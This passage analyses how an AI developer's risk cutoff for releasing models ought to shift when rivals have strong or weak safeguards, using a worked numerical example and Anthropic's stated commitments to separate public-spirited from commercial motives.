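The most useful case is a rival with strong safeguards, because it takes sales but gives attackers no new help. A developer that cares about society therefore has no reason to raise its cutoff in response. An outsider would look for a developer that did so after losing customers to a company whose safeguards were at least as good as its own. The data would include independent tests of how easily attackers get past each company's safeguards, figures on which customers switched, and the developer's recorded probabilities before and after they switched.

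A rival's free, unprotected model provides a less decisive test. The table is based on the assumption that courts and the public blame a developer for attacks that used its own model, even if another model would have worked as well. But a developer could also be hurt by a backlash against the whole industry, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. Suppose half of the commercial developer's 1% share of the harm comes from such a backlash, and the rival's model makes 90% of that half unavoidable. The developer's share then falls to 0.55%, and its cutoff rises from 20% to about 31%. A selfish company can therefore also raise its cutoff in response to a rival's weak safeguards.

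Even the case of the well-protected rival could mislead an outsider if the developer sincerely believes that its own lead benefits the world. It would then count every lost customer as a social loss, however safe the rival was. An outsider can address this by asking the developer to state the value of its lead, and its view of each rival's safeguards, before the sales figures are known. Criticism of a rival's safeguards would be much less convincing if the developer first raised it after losing customers to that rival.

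When a careless rival adds strong safeguards, m falls, and a public-spirited developer should lower its cutoff again even if it is still losing customers. A commercial developer has no such reason to tighten. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors once they have all contained the risk, and to delay until it can, which commits it to the public-spirited response. If rivals meet that condition while Anthropic is behind them in sales, it would lose customers by keeping the promise, and it could not claim that they were leaving for a more dangerous product.
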